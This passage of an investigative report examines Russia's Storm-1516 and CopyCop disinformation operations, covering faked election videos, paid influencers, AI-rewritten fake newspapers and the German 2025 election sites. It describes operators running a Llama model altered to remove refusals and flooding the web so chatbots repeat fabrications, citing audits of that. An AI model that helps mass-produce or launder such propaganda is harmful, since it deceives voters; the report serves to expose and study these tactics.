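- On 13 October, an account called Black Insurrectionist posted screenshots of supposed emails that appeared to have been doctored.
- On 16 October, the video with the stolen identity appeared.

Linvill, the Clemson researcher, saw direct links to Storm-1516 in at least two of the four. Researchers have not tied the Black Insurrectionist account to Russia, and CBS attributes the China claim to people outside the Russian operation. By 16 October, Americans had been sharing similar accusations for more than a week, some of which had started in the US. The video's five million views were partly due to the interest those accusations had created.

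Linvill called Dougan's part in the first interview "basically a neon sign" pointing to Russia, and thought Russia wanted people to know. That is hard to reconcile with the care the operators took to hide their part in other stories. Perhaps they didn't mind investigators recognising Dougan, because most people who later came across the claim would not know who he was.

### Deepfake or impostor

VIGINUM classes the Walz video as a probable deepfake, in which AI generates or alters the speaker's face or voice. It suggests that the makers may have used the former pupil's photographs, and cites the Post's article in support. But most of the experts the Post consulted disagreed. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, called it a "cheap fake", in which one man pretends to be another. His team's software found no evidence of generative AI, and he attributed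 the distortions around the mouth to compression. Siwei Lyu's students at the University at Buffalo found no clear signs of AI either, and thought a face swap or artificial lip movements unlikely. Oren Etzioni, whose organisation makes a detection tool, found signs of altered sound but thought the footage was probably real.

Another specialist, Andrew Lensen of Victoria University in Wellington, thought the video was likely a deepfake. He told Williams (2024), in *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, that the upper and lower teeth often merged and the eyebrows moved at the wrong moments. He added that the low resolution made it hard to be sure, and that forgers often reduce a video's quality to hide their work.

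The speaker looked nothing like the man he claimed to be, which supports the impostor theory, because a face generated from photographs would presumably have been a better likeness. A real actor with an altered voice would fit most of the findings, including Check Your Fact's conclusion that the audio was AI-generated.

The network did use synthetic voices in other stories. US intelligence officials thought the CIA video in April used one, and VIGINUM thinks the false recordings of Barack Obama that a CopyCop site published in August did too. But the operators could also hire someone to play a witness, as they did for the Harris story. An official who briefed reporters on the Walz video listed "staged direct-to-camera videos" among the Russians' tactics, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. intel officials say Russia is behind attempts to smear Tim Walz* (2024).

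### A hundred dollars for the Haitian video

On 31 October, the X account @AlphaFox78 published a video in which a man who said he was from Haiti claimed he would vote for Harris more than once in Georgia. Georgia's Secretary of State, who oversees elections there, said everything in the video was fake, from the actors to the identity cards. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, noted that the man held up two sets of driving licences with different photographs, and asked why anybody would admit to electoral fraud while showing his personal details. Users also shared the claim in an X group with more than 58,000 members, which Elon Musk's political action committee had created for reports of voter fraud.

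The account belonged to a Trump supporter in Massachusetts and had more than 650,000 followers. He told Rosales and Murphy of CNN, on condition of anonymity, that Simeon Boikov had offered him $100 to post the video (*A pro-Trump influencer says a Russian agent paid him $100*). Boikov, an Australian known online as AussieCossack, works for Russian state media and has been living in the Russian consulate in Sydney since December 2022. CNN saw documents showing that Boikov was a registered foreign agent for Russia in Australia.

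Boikov had paid the man $100 on about ten other occasions. "It started with memes, and it seemed innocent," he said. By the time the requests turned to election videos, he was used to taking the money and "didn't think anything of it", he told CNN. He also admitted taking money to post the false claim that Harris and her husband had warned the musician Sean Combs before federal agents raided his homes. A Rumble account tied to CopyCop had published that story before @AlphaFox78 amplified it. In the same week, @AlphaFox78 was the first to publish another fabrication.

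The influencer had good reason to present himself as a dupe. Someone else with knowledge of the arrangement confirmed that Boikov had sent him several payments, but only his own word supports his claim that he did not know Boikov worked for Russian state media. He gave CNN cropped screenshots in which he appeared to ask whether the video was genuine. Boikov replied that he had no reason to doubt it and that "some big accounts have posted it". CNN found that @AlphaFox78 was the first to post it, so Boikov's claim about big accounts was probably a lie. The influencer's question suggests that he had some doubts before he published the video.

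The eleven payments came to only about $1,100, or roughly $100 each. CNN's article says in one place that the video had more than half a million views before the influencer deleted it, and in another that it had more than 2.6 million. Depending on which figure is right, Boikov paid between about four and twenty cents per thousand views. Another Russian scheme that year was far more expensive. US prosecutors accused two employees of RT, the state broadcaster, of channelling nearly $10 million to right-wing American influencers through a company called Tenet Media. One contract included $400,000 a month, enough to pay for 4,000 posts at Boikov's rate, and a $100,000 signing bonus, according to Fortune (2024).

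### What a paid influencer adds and what he can reveal

A paid influencer hides a story's origin as a burner account does and gives it authority as a bought newspaper article does. He is a real person with years of messages and no visible tie to Russia. Anyone who repeats a video he publishes can cite him rather than an unknown channel. Nobody has to write an article, and no label such as "sponsored" reveals the payment.

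Fact-checkers also lose the day or two in which they might find a story on an obscure channel before it spreads. The operators could not have won the trust of so many followers with a new account in a few weeks, but they could pay to use someone else's.

An influencer is less useful for making a story look confirmed, because a newspaper article suggests that a journalist has looked into the claim, whereas @AlphaFox78 had only passed on a clip. The lack of apparent confirmation probably mattered less for a voting video five days before an election than it would have for a supposed property deal in Egypt. The operators also kept using their other methods. The false Combs story began on a CopyCop account only a day before the Haitian video.

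Paid influencers pose a risk to the operators that burner accounts with invented owners don't, because they can talk to reporters. The man in Massachusetts gave interviews over several days and showed reporters his messages. He said Boikov had told him not to speak to CNN and later blocked him on Telegram. VIGINUM had to infer most of the payments from posting patterns, but this recipient described being paid and named the person who sent the money. He could also delete the post without asking the operators, although copies remained in circulation.

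Still, the exposure went no further than Boikov. CNN could not establish his exact role or rank in the network, and the influencer said he did not know where the video came from. People paid through an intermediary can reveal little about the operators. After confessing, the influencer kept posting about the election, and some of his posts drew millions of views. His confession makes VIGINUM's suspicions about other large accounts more plausible, but each would need its own evidence.

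### Comments under real news articles

The operators also reached established audiences by planting comments under articles on at least five American and British news sites: Breitbart, the Gateway Pundit, Fox News, the New York Post and the Daily Mail. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, identified 194 inauthentic users behind the comments. Some repeated a false story in their own words, and others linked to the network's material.

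One of these users, "Dan From Ohio", falsely claimed that somebody was destroying Trump ballots in Bucks County, according to AlterNet's *Russian disinformation agents target right-wing sites ahead of US election*. The operators were spreading the same story through the staged video, so a reader who had seen the video on X might have taken a comment from an apparently ordinary American under a news article as confirmation. VIGINUM thinks the operators picked tabloids and outlets popular with the far right for these comments, whose readers they probably expected to be more receptive.

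Like sponsored articles, comments appear on the page of a publication that readers know, but the operators don't have to go through a sales department or get an editor to agree to the text. Comments are also much less prominent, and readers are unlikely to mistake them for the newspaper's own reporting. The technique is older than Storm-1516. In early 2021, pro-Kremlin trolls targeted more than 32 outlets in 16 countries, often commenting early to set the tone for the replies. The count of 194 users shows that the 2024 effort was organised, but it doesn't measure how many people read the comments or believed them.

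### How quickly officials blamed Russia

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, publicly attributed several of the stories to Russia before the vote. It announced the first two in regular election briefings and the others in joint statements with the FBI and CISA, the federal agency that helps protect election systems.

| False story | First published | Federal attribution | Delay |
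|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and the hit-and-run | 2 September | 23 September | 21 days |
| Walz and the former pupil | 16 October | 22 October | 6 days |
| Trump ballots destroyed in Pennsylvania | 24 October | 25 October | 1 day |
| Harris and the Combs raids | 30 October | 1 November | 2 days |
| Haitians voting in Georgia | 31 October | 1 November | 1 day |

Microsoft named Storm-1516 as the source of the Harris story on 17 September, and ODNI's *Election Security Update* (2024) followed six days later. Some of the delay may only reflect ODNI's publishing schedule, since it had released its previous update on 6 September and was not yet issuing a separate statement for each video. ODNI's *Election Security Update* (2024) of 21 October included the Walz attribution, and officials briefed reporters the next day.

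The voting videos were also easier to disprove. ABC News' *US officials say video falsely depicting voter fraud in Georgia* reports that Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican Secretary of State, called the Haitian video "obviously fake" on the evening of the day it appeared. He asked X to remove it, according to Defense One (2024), and federal officials could point to his findings the next day. By contrast, nobody kept a record that could show as quickly that a road accident in 2011 had never happened. Raffensperger's party also mattered, because he was rejecting a story meant to help the Republican candidate.

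The agencies published little of their evidence. In the statement on the Haitian video, ODNI (2024) and its partners cited only "information available to the IC" (intelligence community) and the past behaviour of other Russian influence actors. They blamed "Russian influence actors" without naming Storm-1516. Microsoft, Clemson and VIGINUM connected the stories to this network. Voters who distrusted the government had little evidence by which to judge its claim, whereas CNN's interview gave them a named intermediary and a sum of money.

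Even a statement the next day would have come too late for most of the people who saw the Walz video on X, where its most successful post collected 5.4 million views and disappeared within 22 hours. In their last joint statement before the election, ODNI and its partners therefore warned that more fakes were coming. On election day, the operators released a fake video of Harris supporters assaulting a Trump voter at a polling place. PolitiFact traced it to a claim about Wisconsin and rejected it.

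By September 2025, the US government was dismantling federal efforts to protect elections from foreign interference, according to Euromaidan Press' *Putin’s trolls return with AI-powered media fakes* (2025). Voters therefore could not count on the government to respond as quickly in the 2026 midterms as it had in 2024.

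## The CopyCop sites: fake newspapers written by AI

KBSF-TV, the invented station that falsely accused Kamala Harris, was one of several hundred websites in the CopyCop network. Most articles on these sites are about real events. The operators take reports from real news organisations, rewrite them with a language model, and publish them under the names of journalists who do not exist. Occasionally they add a fabricated story, which readers find among ordinary news about politics, crime and entertainment.

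### From one fake newspaper to hundreds

VIGINUM traces the network's web addresses back to March 2017, the year after Dougan moved to Russia. The early sites were mostly personal. One sold computer equipment, others advertised his business or his book, and some attacked people who had investigated him. By late 2023 he had created the first fake news sites, including DC Weekly and Clear Story News, which spread Storm-1516's earliest stories.

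The BBC and the Clemson researchers exposed DC Weekly in December 2023. From January 2024, Dougan registered dozens of web addresses for supposed American, British and French newspapers. The Miami Chronicle's address dated from February 2024, but according to its page title, it had covered Florida news since 1937. By March the new sites had uploaded more than 19,000 articles, according to *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), the report in which the cybersecurity company Recorded Future first called the network CopyCop.

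That report came out on 9 May 2024. The next day, by VIGINUM's count, Dougan registered at least 84 more addresses. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) puts the total for 10 to 12 May at 120, and suggests that the operators were reacting to the publicity. They kept expanding, and Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) gives a figure of more than 300 sites for the first part of 2025 alone. The published counts cover different periods and include different things:

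| Count | Period | Counted by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | To April 2024 | Recorded Future | Sites that reported their visitors to one shared counter |
| At least 84 | 10 May 2024 | VIGINUM | Addresses registered that day |
| 120 | Almost all 10–12 May 2024 | Recorded Future | New sites, including most or all of the 84 |
| At least 293 | March 2017 to 25 March 2025 | VIGINUM | Active and abandoned sites, including Dougan's personal ones |
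| More than 300 | January to September 2025 | Recorded Future | 94 sites aimed at Germany and at least 200 others |

The last two figures overlap, so adding them together would count some sites twice. The 2025 total also looks too high for a count of new newspapers. It includes the 94 German sites, but VIGINUM found that the operators registered their German addresses between 19 November 2024 and 5 January 2025, so many of the 94 probably date from 2024. More than 30 of the roughly 140 French addresses on Recorded Future's list are mirrors, or copies of other sites in the network. Recorded Future may well have found fewer than 200 distinct fake newspapers that were new in 2025.

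Even so, the network was targeting new audiences. In July 2025 it began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili through an invented fact-checking organisation called Truefact. Several Truefact pages still carried "The World Times", the sample masthead from their design template. Another site posed as a grassroots movement for the independence of Alberta, in Canada, and had its own YouTube and TikTok accounts, which CopyCop sites seldom have.

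### How the operators fill the pages

Much of the work is automatic. Software collects an article and its picture from a real news site, a language model rewrites the text with a political slant, and the CopyCop site publishes the new version under an invented byline. In spring 2024, each site added about one article an hour.

Picture file names showed that the CopyCop sites were rewriting other outlets' articles, because the operators often kept file names that contained the original headline. On 16 May 2024, The Epoch Times, an American newspaper, published a report about a senator's warning of terrorism. By the next day, two CopyCop sites had published versions with new headlines and text, but with the same picture under the same long file name.

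The American-themed sites took most of their material from conservative outlets such as Breitbart and the New York Post, and some from Russian ones such as RT and TASS. The French-language pages relied on mainstream newspapers, including Le Parisien and Le Figaro. The articles got part of their political slant from these sources and the rest from the operators' instructions to the model, which the operators sometimes published by mistake. On one British-themed site, Recorded Future found more than 90 articles containing an instruction to rewrite the text from a conservative position, against President Macron's liberal policies and in favour of working-class French people.

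The 120 sites of May 2024 listed 1,041 journalists between them. Most sites had exactly ten, and four had twenty. The journalists' biographies repeated stock phrases such as "is an accomplished journalist", which led Recorded Future to conclude that AI had written them too.

All this material gives visitors months of plausible news to scroll through, which KBSF-TV lacked. The operators register web addresses in batches and leave most of them idle, or use them to post rewritten articles, until they want one for a fabrication. Recorded Future found 35 American-themed sites that the operators had registered on 29 January 2025. By the time of its report that September, only six had carried original fake stories or appeared on social media, while the other 29 had published only rewritten news.

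### What AI changed at DC Weekly

DC Weekly ran for more than two years before it began using AI, so researchers could compare its output before and after the change. For *Generative propaganda*, a study in PNAS Nexus, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly every article the site had published since June 2021. They did so before the BBC exposed the site, when its operators had no reason to clean up the archive. They then analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

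Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from the Gateway Pundit and RT, at most replacing the source's name with its own. From that day its articles had new wording, but their facts, quotations and pictures still often matched an article published elsewhere that day, usually by Fox News or Russian state media. One of the first rewritten articles included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

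After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before it, leaving out a slump in the two months just before the switch that would have made the increase look larger. The operators seem to have used AI to choose articles as well as rewrite them. Some published texts included a score for the importance of the original, such as 75 for a Fox News report on alleged abuses at the US tax authority.

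To measure the range of subjects, the researchers used a topic model, a program that groups words which tend to occur together and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. They chose a version with 28 topics and calculated the entropy of each article's topic shares:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article entirely about one topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article divides more evenly among several. The average rose from 0.29 before AI to 0.45 afterwards, an increase of about 55 per cent, though Wack and colleagues call it almost double. The average rose with every number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48.

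This measure is not ideal evidence that DC Weekly covered more subjects, because it shows how mixed the average article was. A newspaper that devoted each article to a different single subject would score zero, however wide its coverage. The list of sources is better evidence. Before they used AI, the operators depended on a few partisan sites whose articles already had the tone they wanted. Afterwards, they could use translated Russian articles and mainstream reports whose tone the model would change.

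A second program scored how well labels fitted the articles. Between June and October 2023, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The Hamas attack of 7 October could have caused some of these changes, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers accounted for articles about Israel and Ukraine.

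In a survey experiment, people judged articles from before and after the switch. The AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the copied ones, and the site seemed no less credible, even though the operators had more than doubled their output. The experiment could not show how many people would have come across the articles on their own.

The study covers one site, and its operators changed their sources at the same time as they adopted AI. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other internal changes may have contributed to the higher output. The shift in subjects is even harder to attribute to AI alone, since a site that stops copying the Gateway Pundit and starts rewriting Fox News will cover different things with or without AI. But the two changes were connected, because copying Fox News word for word would not have given the operators the slant they wanted.

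### Seeding and amplification

CopyCop sites have published some of Storm-1516's stories first, mostly from May 2024 onwards. One was a false report that Paris had renamed a bridge in honour of the Red Army. The French-language site Infos Indépendants published it on 5 May 2024, with a video of a man asking passers-by what they thought. VIGINUM recognised the same man in two other operations. In one, he played a reporter investigating Zelensky's supposed property in France.

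The sites repeat stories that others published first, such as the false accusation against Tim Walz, and they also repeat one another's. In March 2025, Clear Story News falsely claimed that Zelensky was using American aid to pay journalists for negative coverage of Donald Trump. It cited a document on Ukrainian presidential letterhead that was almost certainly forged. Two of the new American-themed sites, USA Times News and All States News, then ran the story.

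A CopyCop site can also give another fake site a foreign source to cite. In June 2025 a website posing as Armenia's Green party falsely accused the French nuclear company Orano of colluding with the US government to bury waste in an Armenian national park. It attributed the story to French media reports, but the link led to Courrier France 24, a CopyCop site that had published its article two days earlier. The operators controlled both the story and its foreign source. However, anyone who identifies one of the two sites can quickly find the other.

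### Single-use sites and the false €100 offer

The operators also build some sites for a single story. VIGINUM identified at least seven of these, including one that impersonated Ensemble, the coalition that supported President Macron in the 2024 French parliamentary elections. Macron announced the elections on 9 June, and the operators registered ensemble-24.fr on 19 June, eleven days before the first round. The coalition's real address was ensemble-2024.fr.

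The page copied the coalition's design and falsely offered voters a €100 "Macron bonus" for their vote. To claim it, they had to send their social security number to an e-mail address that belonged to Macron's party. The operators would not have received these messages, so they were probably not trying to collect personal data. They more likely wanted people to believe that the coalition was buying votes, and the genuine address made the page look more authentic to anyone who checked it.

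Two of the other sites posed as Harris's campaign, one as the German defence ministry and one as the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The fake institute site carried invented quotations from Western military officers about Russia's Oreshnik missile. The remaining two supported false stories that Zelensky had bought a hotel and casino in Cyprus and a hotel in Courchevel, a French ski resort. These sites work more like forged documents than newspapers. A reader who doubts that a hotel exists can look it up and find a website made by the people who invented the story.

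At least one CopyCop site has no obvious purpose. In August 2024, somebody registered a web address for an invented French royalist party. Recorded Future links the site to CopyCop through its server but found no mention of it anywhere else. The operators may have abandoned it or been saving it for later.

### From OpenAI's models to their own servers

DC Weekly's first rewritten articles came from an OpenAI model, and Recorded Future found many signs of OpenAI's models on the newer sites in spring 2024. The operators therefore depended on an American company that could close their accounts. They also relied on Western hosting companies, and documents that The Washington Post obtained indicate that such companies blocked several of Dougan's sites around the beginning of 2024. He then set up his own server, with money from the GRU, according to the US Treasury.

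By 2025, Recorded Future thought it very likely that the network was running its own language models. These were probably versions of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets others download, altered to remove its built-in refusals. Several pieces of evidence support this. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an uncensored Llama model and said he had asked TASS for articles to train Western models on the Russian point of view. In March, one of his web addresses showed the login page of a program for chatting with privately run models. In a June interview with French television, he showed a script that started such a model.

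The exact version of the model is less certain. An article from February 2025 included AI output that gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, but Meta lists March 2023 for the closest match. Recorded Future acknowledges that models often get this date wrong when asked, so the mismatch does not rule out that version, though the stated date does little to confirm it.

Running their own models protected the operators from losing an account and kept AI companies from monitoring what they generated, but it also seems to have caused mistakes. Altering a model so that it no longer refuses requests can make it worse at following instructions. Some CopyCop articles include generated text requesting clearer instructions. In June 2025, Silver City News published a false "exclusive" about leaked NATO reports of a huge upcoming Russian attack. The article ended with a note that the rewrite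 was meant to be a clear and concise summary of the original.

### How investigators connect the sites

The earliest sites were easy to connect because they all reported their visitors to the same counter, which ran on an address belonging to Dougan and gave each site a number. Recorded Future tested which numbers worked and found twelve sites. DC Weekly and Clear Story News also shared a security certificate with the counter. Browsers use a certificate to confirm that they have reached the right site, and anyone who obtains one for several addresses normally has to control them all. A single server on a Moscow telephone company's network hosted some of the British and American titles.

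The sites used a counter that sent their traffic figures to Dougan. This is strong evidence of common ownership, because unrelated publishers would have no reason to share those figures with him. Such evidence became scarcer after the May 2024 report. The new sites did not use the counter, and the operators moved them to servers in the United States. VIGINUM found that the operators also relied more on services that hide a site's real server, chose hosting companies in the target country, and gave almost every site a different design.

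Investigators now rely more on combinations of weaker clues. Recorded Future found many of the 120 sites through their registration dates and shared image files. It also listed more than 40 disposable email addresses that the operators had used to register the French sites of 2025 in groups. VIGINUM linked the false Ensemble page to the network partly because the page used the same two server addresses as a fake Berlin weekly. That would be weak evidence by itself, since many unrelated customers can share a commercial server, but Microsoft and Recorded Future also linked the page to the network.

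The Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Prigozhin set up in 2021, publishes some of its supposed investigations on CopyCop sites, as do media connected to Russian intelligence. A false story on one of these sites may therefore come from another Russian group using Dougan's network, so even a well-established link between a site and CopyCop does not show who wrote a particular article.

### Whether anyone reads the rewritten news

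In June 2024, Recorded Future judged that the AI-written articles were unlikely to affect the American election as much as the targeted fakes. The articles had received almost no attention on social media, except for those on the new French site. Stories made by people received much more, and known Russian influence groups regularly promoted them.

The company's own examples show that this success was uneven. On 1 April 2024, the London Crier published the false story that Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, King Charles's former residence, for £20 million. One social media post about it drew more than 250,000 views in a day. A video that falsely accused Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, of helping a Russian steel company evade sanctions had about 2,700 views on YouTube roughly a week after it appeared. That count excludes copies on other platforms, but the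 effort put into a fabrication clearly does not guarantee it an audience.

The operators' behaviour supports Recorded Future's judgement. When they stopped using their visitor counter, they lost detailed figures on who was reading the new sites. That would be a serious loss for a publisher trying to build a readership, but it mattered much less to people who needed a respectable-looking page for an influencer to link to.

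### Chatbots that repeat the fakes

The sites may also reach people who never visit them, through chatbots that treat them as sources. In an audit for NewsGuard, Sadeghi (2024) tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 19 false stories that NewsGuard had linked to Dougan's network. The chatbots gave 570 answers, or three per story from each. They repeated the false claim outright in 152 answers and with a disclaimer in another 29. The remaining 389 contained no misinformation. Some of the chatbots cited the fake local newspapers as reliable sources.

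NewsGuard's headline rate of 32 per cent includes answers with disclaimers, and without them it would be 27 per cent. Both figures cover only questions about stories NewsGuard already knew to be false, so they don't measure how often chatbot answers in general contain Russian disinformation. Few people would ask about most of these stories unless they had seen the claim somewhere. The combined rate also doesn't show differences between products, and a few very poor chatbots could account for much of it. NewsGuard sent a version of the results that named the companies to the US AI Safety Institute and the European Commission.

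The results of such tests depend heavily on the questions asked. The academic audit *LLMs as information warriors* (2024) used 28 prompts about common Kremlin narratives, including whether Russian soldiers commit war crimes in Ukraine, and set a reference answer for each. A chatbot can draw on plenty of reliable reporting to answer a question like that. But when a story about a politician is invented, the operators and their helpers may have written most of the available material, at least until fact-checkers respond. NewsGuard's test was therefore close to a worst case. It is still relevant, because someone who has just seen a strange claim on X may well ask a chatbot whether it is true.

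Audits also go out of date. The academic researchers questioned three chatbots in October 2023 and again in May 2024, and between the two rounds Google renamed one of them and replaced its underlying model. Newer models have since replaced those in NewsGuard's 2024 audit, so its 32 per cent figure describes only how chatbots handled these stories that summer.

A false story can enter a chatbot's answer because the model learned it from web pages in its training data or because the chatbot found it in a live search. The laundering chain makes both more likely by spreading the same story across African news sites, pro-Russian commentators' pages and the CopyCop network. Recorded Future points out that a language model can treat these as separate sources that confirm one another. Influencing such systems is now a declared aim, which Dougan spoke of at the Moscow round table in January 2025.

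### How the Pravda network differs

NewsGuard's next widely quoted figure, from a 2025 audit, is also about a third, but it concerns a different operation, the Pravda network. The audit tested ten chatbots on false claims from this network, which VIGINUM exposed in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a new language model. Its sites republish material from other pro-Russian sources in bulk and in many languages, whereas CopyCop rewrites the news and adds original fabrications.

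Researchers have suggested that the Pravda network's main purpose is to flood the training data of language models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". They infer this largely from its output, which seems far too large for its human readership. The argument fits CopyCop less well, because its operators put so much work into reaching people through staged videos and paid influencers.

The two networks still overlap. VIGINUM found that Pravda sites relayed at least fifteen of the 77 Storm-1516 stories, so a chatbot that repeats one of those stories may have drawn on either network or on another source. NewsGuard tested different claims in its two audits, so the similar rates do not show that chatbots failed to improve between 2024 and 2025.

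The developers of TildeOpen removed the Pravda network's sites from their model's Russian-language training data, along with others under EU sanctions. Filtering by address works well against a large network that researchers have already mapped. It would work less well against CopyCop, whose operators registered 84 new addresses in one day. Filtering training data also cannot stop a chatbot from finding a new site when it searches the web.

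## Germany's 2025 election: sites registered before the campaign

Some of the websites that carried Storm-1516's stories in 2024 were only days old when the operators used them. For Germany's federal election on 23 February 2025, the operators registered about a hundred German-language web addresses in advance, between 19 November 2024 and 5 January 2025. They began using them for false stories on 6 December 2024, eleven weeks before the vote.

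Storm-1516's operators had to work quickly. Germans had expected to vote in September 2025 until Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition collapsed on 6 November 2024. The operators registered the first sites thirteen days later. They had already tried the method on American voters, so they mainly needed German names and German text.

They had also attacked German targets before. In July 2024, a non-existent newspaper, the Berliner Wochenzeitung, falsely reported that somebody had thrown a pig's head with a pro-Ukrainian slogan into a Berlin mosque. The Baerbock story followed that summer. In early November, a deepfake video showed a supposed former colleague of Marcus Faber, the chair of parliament's defence committee, falsely accusing him of being a Russian agent. Hock, Bernhard and colleagues (2025), in *Influence operation exposed*, note that the video came out the day before the coalition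 collapsed, which may be why it attracted little attention.

### What the operators gained by registering early

Hock and colleagues count at least 99 new addresses, registered in three waves, and 102 German-language sites in all. The difference matches the three older sites that had carried the mosque, Baerbock and Faber stories. In January 2025 only a few of the new sites were still empty, and most of the others had published only rewritten news.

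The anonymous researchers of gnidaproject explained in Raw Story's *After U.S. election, Kremlin propagandist sets sights on German vote* that the operators activated these sites one at a time, as needed, just as they had with their American sites. If fact-checkers exposed one site or its host closed it, the operators still had dozens that nobody had connected with a false story. Names such as Widerhall ("Echo") and Wochenüberblick aus Berlin ("Weekly Overview from Berlin") were vague enough for almost any subject, so the operators did not have to decide in November whom they would attack in February.

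NewsGuard found that the operators took the news they rewrote from right-wing outlets such as Compact, blogs sympathetic to Russia and RT's German service. These sources gave the sites a political slant, so a false story about immigration would not have looked out of place there.

However, even the oldest of the new addresses had existed for only a month on 19 December, when one of the sites published the story about Kenyan workers. Anyone who looked up the registration dates could have seen this. Registering so many addresses together also left patterns that later helped investigators find them.

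### The false story about 1.9 million Kenyan workers

The story grew out of a real agreement to let skilled Kenyans live and work in Germany. The two countries' leaders signed it in September 2024, during a visit to Germany by Kenya's president, William Ruto. GADMO's *New 2024 border control measures in Germany spark false claims* describes how misleading claims about the agreement spread online almost immediately. One rumour was that Germany would no longer admit Africans even if they had visas.

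Another put the number of jobs for Kenyans at 250,000. Germany's interior ministry called this "clearly false" and said the agreement contained no numbers or quotas, according to The Standard's *Government clarifies labor agreement with Germany, dismisses claims of 250,000 jobs*. Applicants still had to meet the strict requirements of Germany's skilled immigration law. Three months later, the operators used a figure more than seven times as large, equal to about one Kenyan in thirty.

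On 19 December, a fake German news site called Presseneu falsely reported that Germany planned to bring in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. It cited articles in two established outlets, the Kenyan news site Tuko and The South African, but somebody had paid each outlet to publish its article. The false Baerbock story had relied on a single paid article, in a Nigerian newspaper. Using two articles from different countries made the Kenyan story appear independently confirmed.

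The South African told Correctiv that it had received 12,000 rand, or about €620, but did not provide the customer's contact details. A man who said he was the intermediary later contacted the reporters. He claimed to have paid for the article "as part of a larger paid campaign", but did not name his client. Tuko did not answer Correctiv's questions.

This is better evidence than a "sponsored" label because the seller confirmed the payment and gave the amount, but it leads only to a broker. If the broker was telling the truth about a larger campaign, the same client may also have paid for the Tuko article, but nobody has confirmed that.

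The operators paid €620 for an article in The South African, about six times what Simeon Boikov paid an American influencer for a post. The influencer could show a video to hundreds of thousands of followers, whereas few German voters read The South African, but the article gave Presseneu a foreign newspaper to cite.

### The German amplifiers

The Presseneu article spread on X and Telegram within hours. Alina Lipp, a pro-Russian German influencer, shared it the same day on her Telegram channel, which had more than 180,000 subscribers. Hock and colleagues noticed that she and a few other German-speaking activists were repeatedly among the first to share the network's stories. Boikov had also been among the first to post the Baerbock story on X, and he shared the false story about the mosque.

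It is unclear whether anyone paid the German amplifiers. In early December, an anonymous right-wing influencer who posts as "Ganesha" said he had turned down paid advertising from "a patriotic shop", and so had not shared something that was almost certainly fake. He was referring to a story about Robert Habeck, the Green candidate for chancellor. A few days later he shared the Kenyan story, joking that he had not been paid by Putin, Mossad or Trump. His account suggests that somebody was buying posts in Germany, as Boikov had in the United States, but Ganesha did not respond to Correctiv. Two of the other activists denied that anyone had offered them money.

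The regular amplifiers also had links to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Prigozhin set up. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told Correctiv that the foundation's mission was to recruit influencers around the world to spread disinformation. Smirnova, Schwarz and Nazari (2025), in *Storm-1516 and R-FBI*, also examine the foundation alongside the attempts to interfere in the German election. Some of the links are weak. One activist who appeared on the foundation's website said it had taken a video from his Telegram group and edited it, and he distanced himself from the organisation. Others had repeatedly shared its articles, which shows sympathy but does not prove that they took instructions.

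### Habeck, Merz and the ballot videos

The first three stories after the registrations began targeted Habeck. The first falsely accused him of a sexual assault years earlier. The Kenyan story came next, and the third falsely implicated him in a multi-million corruption scandal over paintings, according to DW, Germany's international broadcaster. Another false story from this period was that the German army was mobilising 500,000 men for an operation in Eastern Europe.

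In February 2025 the operators began targeting Friedrich Merz, the conservative candidate, who became chancellor after the election. They kept inventing stories about him once he was in office, including one about a scandal involving polar bears.

In the last week of the campaign, the network also spread videos set in Leipzig and Hamburg that falsely suggested election officials were cheating the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). Some showed ballot papers with the AfD missing. In another, a woman appeared to open postal votes from the Hamburg-Mitte constituency and shred those for the AfD. Correctiv debunked the Hamburg video on 20 February, according to CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact-checks.

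The shredding video had almost the same plot as the staged video of somebody tearing up Trump ballots in Pennsylvania four months earlier. A story like this can be useful to its makers whatever the result, because AfD supporters could use it to explain a poor showing or to believe that a good one should have been better.

The available figures on reach are patchy. Euromaidan Press' *Russia spreads fake videos to sway German elections toward pro-Russian AfD* cites Der Spiegel's finding that most posts of the ballot videos had few views. One post by a well-known conspiracy account had more than 500,000 views and 1,200 shares. For the Kenyan story, the size of Lipp's channel gives only a rough idea of the potential audience, since many subscribers would not have opened the post. The reach of the Habeck and Merz stories is even harder to assess because the reports describe their content and distribution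 in more detail than their audience.

### How Correctiv found the sites

The Kenyan story led investigators to the rest of the network. Presseneu was still online when Correctiv's reporters looked into it, and on the same server they found two similar sites that had not yet appeared anywhere else. They then worked with gnidaproject to search for other addresses with the same features and found dozens.

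The sites' registration details and content show that they belonged together. The operators had combined random names with random addresses and used similar Gmail accounts, each of which linked three sites. Many sites also carried the same articles in slightly different AI-written versions. Linvill examined some of the sites and thought they were clearly consistent with Storm-1516. Correctiv and NewsGuard connected the sites to Dougan through technical similarities to his English-language sites. Reuters' *Russia-linked AI websites aim to dupe German voters, study finds* (2025) reported that their findings linked all 102 sites to him.

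Correctiv published its investigation on 23 January 2025, a month before the vote, along with a list of the addresses. By then the operators had used only some of the sites for false stories, so readers and journalists could recognise the others before they published one. The operators had made little attempt to hide the servers. They had rented them from three companies, which reacted differently when Correctiv contacted them:

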